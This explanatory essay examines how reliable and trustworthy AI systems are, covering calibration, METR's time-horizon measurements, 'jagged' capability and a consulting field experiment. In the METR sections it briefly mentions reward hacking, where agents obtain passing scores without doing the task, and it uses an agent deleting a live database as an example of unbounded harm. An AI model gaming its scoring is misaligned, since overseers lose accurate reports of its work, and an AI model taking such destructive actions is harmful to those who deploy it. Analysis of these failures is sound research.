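# How far AI systems are from being trustworthy, and whether developers can tell when one will fail

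## What it means for an AI system to be trustworthy

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy to the extent that people are right to rely on it. AI systems now write software, answer medical questions, process refunds and drive cars, and some of their work would take a skilled person hours. They also fail at tasks that look easy, and their wrong answers often look just like right ones. People who use these systems want to know how often they will fail and, better still, when. Whether developers can predict this is a separate question from how well the systems perform.

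### Trustworthy and trusted

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, lists meanings of "trustworthy" that range from transparency and public confidence in institutions to justified reliance on a system's technical robustness. Justified reliance is the meaning that matters for predicting failures.

An AI system is trustworthy when it deserves to be relied on for a stated task, under stated conditions and at stated stakes. A change in any of the three can change whether it is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) made the same point about people in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her BBC Reith Lectures. She said that she might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and her bank with a current account but not with her life savings. Similarly, a program that drafts refund decisions for a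 clerk to read may make few enough errors to be relied on for that task, but too many to pay the refunds overnight with nobody watching.

Trust in an AI system is a fact about the people who trust it, so it may not match how trustworthy the system is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) offers a way to tell whether the two match. In its account, a person trusts a system to keep a particular "contract", such as reading chest scans correctly, and the trust is warranted only if the system's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. We can test this by imagining a change in that ability. Suppose a supplier swapped a hospital's scan reader for a much worse one, and the doctors went on relying on it just as before, however many scans it misread. Their trust was unwarranted even in the years when the original reader was giving them right answers.

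How much people trust an AI system can also differ from how much they rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who seek health information from chatbots, uses an older distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. It cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it. Some researchers therefore aim for reliance that suits the system and the task, rather than more trust.

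Some philosophers would never call a machine "trustworthy". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system bears them no goodwill and they cannot hold it responsible, so in Ryan's view they rely on it rather than trust it. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. Simion and Kelp take the opposite view in *Beyond the algorithm*. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, which does not require goodwill. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those that emerge from a history of successful performance. The dispute makes little difference to predicting failures, since both sides accept that people can rely on a machine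 wisely or foolishly. Ryan's worry about responsibility is still relevant, because when a system misreads a scan, any blame for not foreseeing the error falls on a company or a person.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report it as a success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

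Two AI systems with the same success rate can differ widely in reliability. Suppose two AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps to finish a job, each have a success rate of 80% on the same 100 jobs. One always completes the same 80 and fails at the other 20, so its owner soon learns which jobs not to give it. The other has an 80% chance of completing any job on each attempt. It will complete a given job three times in a row only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and its owner can't learn from experience which jobs to withhold.

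*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm. It draws these from engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making.

Consistency means that a system repeating the same job under the same conditions gets the same result, taking much the same steps and using similar resources. Taking similar steps matters when someone has to audit the work, though some variety may be welcome in open-ended creative work. Robustness means that performance holds up, or at least declines gradually, when conditions change. For example, a tool might time out, a database might return its columns in a different order, or a customer might ask to "end my plan" when the tests used "cancel my subscription".

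Predictability means that people can anticipate which attempts will fail, typically because the system assigns them low confidence. Bounded harm concerns how much damage a failure does. A success rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that formats a file badly and one that deletes a company's live database. A high average can also mislead, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time may do catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

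None of the four follows from capability. A system with limited abilities can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work, while a very capable one can be erratic. A system that succeeded at every task every time would necessarily be perfectly consistent, but whether capability and reliability rise together below that level is an empirical question.

A reliable system may still not be trustworthy. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient, partly because a system can consistently meet a specification that is wrong for the person using it. The reliability needed also depends on the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone. In aviation, where the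 stakes are very high, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### Three things a developer might know

The question whether developers can tell when a system will fail runs together three kinds of knowledge.

Developers may know a system's overall failure rate, for example that about thirty of every thousand refund requests will go wrong. That is enough to set a price, buy insurance or drop the idea, but not to predict which thirty requests will go wrong.

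Developers may know which kinds of case a system fails on. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco. The car is unlikely to have encountered snow, so it is more likely to fail in a Boston winter. Engineers who foresee the change can prepare for it, but Rudner and Toner think that in most cases nobody can know in advance what unexpected situations a system will encounter. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers built and tested a system and those it encounters in use. A shift also makes the measured overall failure rate unreliable, because that rate depends on the mix of cases tested.

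Or developers may know that the system is failing on its current task. This is the most useful knowledge and the hardest to get. It lets someone stop the work or defer the case to a human expert or another system. Without it, the failure goes unnoticed. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) notes that machine-learning systems often fail without warning while showing high confidence. In one example, an image classifier assigned higher confidence (0.94) to a picture it misclassified than to one it classified correctly.

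A developer can know how often an AI system fails without knowing when it will fail. If an agent has a four-in-five chance of succeeding at each job, its owner could know its failure rate exactly and still be unable to predict which jobs it will fail.

### Who knows what

No single party has all the available knowledge about an AI system. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI develops the model, a bank or hospital builds and deploys a product based on it, and a customer, clerk or doctor uses the product.

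The developer sees more of how an AI system is used than anyone else, but much of what it sees is fragmentary. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), customers' software sends the model separate requests, and the company has no reliable way to join them into one agent's session. It cannot tell whether the financial trades that its model Claude orders are carried out, or whether a person later reviews the work. It can follow sessions from start to finish in its own coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that tests before release cannot fully characterise how agents behave in use, because the user and the surrounding product also shape that behaviour.

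The deploying company knows its own cases and the consequences of a mistake, but it often measures performance less than one might expect. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed teams with agents in real use or in pilots. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent, and reliability was their biggest development problem. A newer model could break a working agent, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages are a rough guide.

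Human evaluation has errors of its own. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examined 2,611 job-style interviews that one deployed agent conducted by voice and video. Two reviewers who graded the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's whole improvement between March and August 2026, which was 0.53 after correction for the reviewers. The agent's reliability also changed between recorded updates, so a company that tested it in spring could not assume the result still held in summer.

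The user knows the case at hand, sometimes in detail that no test captured, and knows what is at stake, but lacks a record of how the system performs across many cases. Someone who asks twenty questions of a system that fails 1% of the time has a more than 80% chance of seeing no failures.

The law can require developers to share some of what they know about a system's reliability with those who deploy it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a system it classes as high-risk to tell the deployer what accuracy to expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This tells the deployer how often the system fails overall and some of the kinds of case in which it may fail, but a warning that a particular output is wrong can come only while the system is running. The duty has not yet taken effect. According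 to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products.

### Calibration and discrimination

A warning about an individual case is often a confidence score, which can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the cases given 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases that succeed from cases that fail, regardless of the average confidence.

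Suppose two systems each do 100 jobs and succeed on 80. System A gives every job a confidence of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help anyone find the 20 failures because they are all the same. System B gives 50 jobs a confidence of 98%, and 49 of them succeed. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 62%, and 31 of them succeed. System B is also perfectly calibrated, but its owner can leave the 98% jobs unchecked and still find 19 of the 20 failures by checking the rest. If system A's owner also has time to check 50 jobs, they can only pick them at random and will find about 10 failures.

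The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each system has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. For system A they are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. For system B the success has the higher confidence in 49 × 19 = 931 pairs. Another 638 are ties (49 × 1 among the 98% jobs and 31 × 19 among the 62% jobs) and count as 319. Its AUROC is therefore 1,250 / 1,600, or about 0.78.

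A score can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. If system B had attached 60% to its better half and 20% to its worse half, its AUROC would still be 0.78, even though both percentages would be far too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case from medicine. Researchers tried two formulas for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. The formulas had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated the risk. With the threshold for treatment at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated formula would select 110 men in every 1,000, and the other would select 206.

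Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A developer with enough results can rescale the confidence scores to match the actual success rates. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases, as Lahoti and colleagues point out, so a failure that ranked above a success will still rank above it. Selective prediction, where a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, depends on that order. Rudner and Toner consider well-calibrated confidence achievable in the laboratory, but they know of no guarantee that it will hold on cases meaningfully different from the training data. Even at its best, system B leaves one failure among the jobs that nobody checks, which may be tolerable for refunds but not for scans.

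### Long jobs and clean tests

A small chance of failure at each step can become a large chance of failure over a long job. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the job. The job then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such jobs, the agent could fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

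If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and this accumulation of errors may be part of the reason. The calculation doesn't predict how any real system will perform, because real steps are not independent and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. But it does show why a good score on single steps should not be read as a good score on the whole job.

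If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a system that passes all n trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists apply this "rule of three" when a side effect has not appeared in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

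Three hundred trials without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of about 1%, and a system that handles 10,000 cases a day would fail about 100 times a day at that rate. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. To demonstrate the aviation target this way, one aircraft would have to fly for more than 300,000 years without a catastrophe. These results hold only if the trials resemble the cases the system will handle in use and the system does not change.

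People can accept all of these definitions and calculations and still disagree about how far AI systems are from being trustworthy. Some expect systems to become more reliable as they become more capable. Others think that even very capable systems will still fail unpredictably. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, report that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability produced only modest gains in reliability. A third group expects the model itself to remain fallible and would base trust on safeguards, through monitoring, human checks and simpler modes that take over when something goes wrong. The most demanding group wants a mathematical proof that a system cannot fail in specified ways, which in O'Neill's terms would remove the need for trust altogether. They want proof because no practical number of clean trials can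 rule out a rare disaster.

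## The view that reliability is coming with capability

People who expect AI systems to become more reliable as they become more capable can cite a measured trend. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, reports very similar trends for tasks that agents complete half the time and tasks they complete 80% of the time. METR expects the same at higher success rates. If it is right, a task that an agent can barely manage today will become routine for it within a few years, and developers can track that progress in the measurements.

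Capability and reliability should also rise together because longer jobs require more reliable steps. Engineers count reliability in "nines", where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If errors build up over a job's steps as in the earlier calculation, an agent must get each step right 99.3% of the time to finish 100-step jobs half the time, and 99.93% of the time for 1,000-step jobs. An agent that moves from the shorter jobs to the longer ones has therefore gained a nine on every step, even though its success rate is still 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, attributes the measure's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

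### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the average. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. The hardest take about 30 hours, according to the journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). One of these is to fix the program that steers a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

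The agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff review any that look like reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve is S-shaped, falling from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^b equals 1/4, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

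A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it succeeded therefore depended in large part on the task, and an owner could learn from experience to predict some of its failures.

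### The latest measurements

METR revised its task set in January 2026 and re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of these estimates and the later figure Lee gives for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
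| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Among models released since 2023, it doubled about every 131 days, with an error range of 107 to 161 days.

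The error ranges for the newest models are wide because METR is running out of tasks that the models fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about eight or twenty hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

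The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. On METR's older task set, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, while its 50% horizon is at about the 16-hour limit.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

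### If the risk of failure were constant

The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons is evidence of how it fails. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If that horizon is h, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

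The measured ratios are below 0.32. The ratio is 0.18 for GPT-5 (25 minutes to 137), 0.22 for o3 (20 minutes to 92, using tdo's figures), and roughly 0.25 for Claude Mythos Preview, although its 50% horizon is very uncertain. A ratio below 0.32 means that an agent fails more often on short tasks than the constant-risk model predicts, so people must give it much shorter tasks before they can depend on it. Beyond the 50% horizon, the agent does better than the constant-risk model predicts.

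Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the risk of failure is constant and below 1 if the risk falls as a task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, close to what METR measured for GPT-5.

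A falling risk needn't mean that agents become more careful as they work. METR's data show whether an agent succeeded at tasks of different lengths, but not at what point it failed. If an agent can't do some tasks, however short they are, many of its failures will be on short tasks, and the risk will appear to fall with length. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, which fits this explanation.

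The ratios also depend on human time being a good measure of difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many of the published 80% horizons are in that 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in an agent's ability can change its horizon a lot.

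### How long another nine would take

Hamilton's result supports the optimists in one respect. As models improved over the years, k barely changed, while the curve's other parameter changed in a way that lowered the risk of failure at every task length. If that continues, the 99% horizon will double as often as the 50% horizon, but from a much lower starting point.

This gives a rough timetable for a job of fixed length. Once failures are rare, their rate is roughly proportional to (1/h)^k, so cutting it tenfold, which adds one nine, requires the horizon h to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k). With a constant risk (k = 1), that is a factor of 10, or 3.3 doublings, which would take about 14 months at METR's rate since 2023. With k = 0.6, it is a factor of 46, or 5.5 doublings, which would take about two years. Each further nine would take as long again. Someone who holds this view can therefore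 expect years of steady work before an agent is fit for high stakes.

The timetable depends on the choice of curve, and the two best candidates differ greatly at high reliability. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", noting that Hamilton's curve makes them one twentieth as long as METR's does and that the data do not strongly favour either curve. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a constant risk of failure implies a 99% horizon of two minutes, while k = 0.6 implies seven seconds.

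### People fail too

Defenders of the view add that AI systems should be compared with the usual alternative, a person who also makes mistakes, rather than with a perfect worker. Waymo makes this argument when it compares its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, as do researchers who compare AI diagnoses with physicians'.

METR's method understates AI systems' time horizons in one respect, because it bases the length of a task only on the people who completed it. If half the professionals fail a task and the others finish in three hours, METR counts it as a three-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%.

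People's success also falls off differently with task length. Ord gives their k as about 0.37, which puts the 80% horizon at only about a twentieth of the 50% horizon. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore succeed more often than the agent on very long tasks and less often on short ones. But METR's contractors were new to each project and in a hurry, and an employee who knows the code would probably fail less often.

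Comparing AI systems with people is a fair way to judge how often they fail. It is less useful for judging whether they give warning when they might be wrong. Employers rely partly on staff to ask when they are unsure, but an AI agent that fails as often as a clerk may hand over incorrect work without flagging any doubt.

### Work that is cheap to check

For some work, the system's trustworthiness hardly matters. A mathematician can have an AI system write a proof in a formal language and run a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before. If the checker accepts the proof, the system's failure rate doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The mathematician still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

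An unreliable agent can produce reliable results if its work is easy to check. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent, and its owner has a perfect checker. The owner can run the agent until an attempt passes, which takes two attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in seven attempts is 1 − 0.5^7, or over 99%. In practice, retrying helps with fewer tasks than this suggests. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. On such tasks the owner would get no answer, however many times the agent tried, though that is usually much better than getting a wrong one.

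Most checkers are less strict than a proof checker. Suppose a set of software tests passes all correct programs and 5% of faulty ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 5% of the programs that pass will be faulty. If it is right only one time in ten, about 31% will be. A weak agent therefore needs a better checker than a strong one. Agents can also exploit automatic scoring, which is why METR needs human reviewers to look for reward hacking. And checking the result is too late if the agent did damage while working, for example by deleting a database.

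Progress has been fastest where results are easy to check. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check for success. In METR's November tests, models tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The argument from easy checking therefore applies well to coding and mathematics, but not to work where only an expert can judge the result.

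### Whether 50% is too low a bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliability. He was responding to excitement about METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that some commentators said had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus replies that the tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at an 80% standard, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He also doubts that the trend will last, comparing it to the growth of a baby that doubles its weight in four months but does not keep doubling it until college.

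METR has practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a single task length would take about 300 trials without a failure, and METR has 228 tasks across all lengths. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result. Lee gives the example of MMLU, an older benchmark of exam-style questions. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no system can honestly score much above 93%.

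METR says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. ErnestScribbler varied METR's treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. People who relied on the trend have also tended to predict too little progress. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher says that the software engineering forecasts they made in January for all of 2026 looked much too conservative a month later. This is good evidence that capability is rising fast, but it also means that an expert with METR's data misjudged the near future.

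Marcus is right that a company cannot judge from a 50% horizon whether an agent is fit to work alone. But he goes too far in saying that the 50% horizon has no bearing on reliability. As long as the curve keeps its shape, a longer 50% horizon means fewer failures on every shorter task. The 80% measurements support this, but extending it to 99% is an extrapolation.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

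METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a clear test of success. Much real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that change along the way. METR acknowledges this and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and succeed substantially less often when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with its results for the messier half of its original tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, though those models are now well over a year old.

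Newer figures from inside AI companies also show a large gap between benchmarks and real tasks. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks are more than 30 times too high for both companies.

The usual reply is that AI systems do worse on messy work but are still improving at it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although often with less robust data, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Agents are improving at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March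 and October. Naam accepts that AI systems are improving but argues that progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply. A developer who wants to predict when an agent will be ready for a particular job therefore needs a trend line from that kind of work and cannot rely on METR's.

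## The view that capable systems still fail unpredictably

A developer with a trend line for the right kind of work would know how often an agent fails, but not which jobs it will fail. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser, writing in AI as Normal Technology, distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature. They expect unreliability to hold back the use of AI agents unless developers work on it directly.

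People who share this view often call AI systems "jagged", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has used. A jagged system does one task well and fails at another that looks much the same. They believe nobody can yet tell which tasks a system will do well and which it will fail.

### What an average hides

A success rate does not show whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or could fail at any of them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an owner can divide tasks between the agent and people only if the agent's failures are fixed and identifiable. A clerk can handle refund requests in foreign currencies if those are the only ones the agent gets wrong. If the agent could get any request wrong, the clerk has to check them all, and the agent saves much less work.

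Sorting requests by type does not help developers predict failures if the same request can produce different results. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the same group sent to a US government standards body, gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two.

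An average can also make a system look safer than its users find it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a system's tasks to a bridge. The pylons are questions the system can answer correctly, and it has to guess between them, so longer spans are riskier. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should refuse the bridge, but would accept it based on the 5-metre figure. A benchmark can mislead users in the same way if it samples a system's weak areas less heavily than their work does, which Gans assumes but does not measure.

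Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. The example also contains an answer to the worry. Although the bridge is as uneven as before, even the longer spans are now within the user's limit, so the user can cross without knowing where the pylons are.

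Narayanan, Kapoor and Rabanser accept that very high accuracy would make irregular failures tolerable. For an agent working alone where the stakes are high, they put the threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They expect each extra nine to be about as hard as the one before. The optimists assume the same, and allow 14 months to two years for each nine. At that rate, an agent that now succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% on jobs of the same length in two to four years, and 99.999% in five to eight. So the two sides differ mainly on whether the measured trend will continue and whether it applies to real work.

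Researchers can produce the same unevenness in small neural networks. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks trained on an artificial task whose intermediate steps the researchers knew. The networks were almost perfect on ordinary data, with an error more than thirty times smaller than the researchers' threshold for success. But on specially constructed inputs, some of their predicted probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points, partly because the networks had learned an uneven version of a calculation the task depends on. Researchers rarely know the intermediate steps in a large commercial model, so they can't look for the fault in this way.

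### Easy for people, hard for machines

People judge a colleague's abilities partly by the difficulty of the tasks the colleague can do, so they assume that someone who can solve a hard equation can also add. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and AI models find difficult might shrink over time.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. They compared the accuracy of several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM, with how difficult people considered each task. The models did worse on harder tasks, but they also made errors on easy ones. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* describes the result as there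 being no "safe zone" in which people can trust a model completely. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks, which worsened the mismatch between their accuracy and how difficult people found the tasks.

Newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer when they might have declined, and they did not decline more often as the tasks became harder. Users therefore couldn't assume that a model was able to handle a question just because it answered. People also couldn't reliably spot the errors. Participants asked to judge whether answers were right misjudged between 10% and 40% of them, according to Futurism.

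These models are now old. The researchers later collected dozens of similar errors by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they call the examples anecdotal. The examples show that the problem persisted in late 2024, but not how common it was.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and AI models on 160 problems that involve inferring the most likely explanation for a set of facts. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, compared with 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right. For this kind of reasoning, then, what people find hard is a useful guide to where a model will fail.

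A model's coding scores are a very poor guide to how it will do on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 85 puzzles, such as counting the loops in a tangle, on which three people averaged 96.1%. In July 2026 the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine of them. Claude Fable 5, which is very strong at coding, solved three. But testing can show that such failures are regular. GPT-5.5 solved none of the puzzles in 11 of the exam's 17 categories, so anyone who has seen the results knows not to give it that kind of work.

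### Consultants with a wrong answer

The best-known experiment on jaggedness tested what happens when professionals use an AI system without knowing where its abilities end. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the field experiment, which was run in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another had OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

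About half the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews.

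| Group | Correct recommendation | Rated coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 7.3 |

Graders who did not know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The consultants with AI scored higher even when they were wrong, so a manager reading their work would have had little reason to suspect an error. The training did not help consultants recognise that the task was unsuitable for AI. The trained group did worse than the untrained group with AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

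The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing that such a task was not easy to find. The experiment therefore shows that a convincing wrong answer can mislead experts, but not how often consultants encounter tasks like this. It also tested only one version of GPT-4, from April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that any given task may come within AI's abilities when a new model is released, and they don't report repeating the brand task with a later model. The 19-point fall in accuracy was measured with GPT-4, and today's models may well find the clue.

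### Three failures in use

Rabanser and colleagues cite three failures of AI products that their developers had judged reasonably capable in internal assessments. None of them shows how often such failures happen, but each raises the question of whether a test would have revealed that failure.

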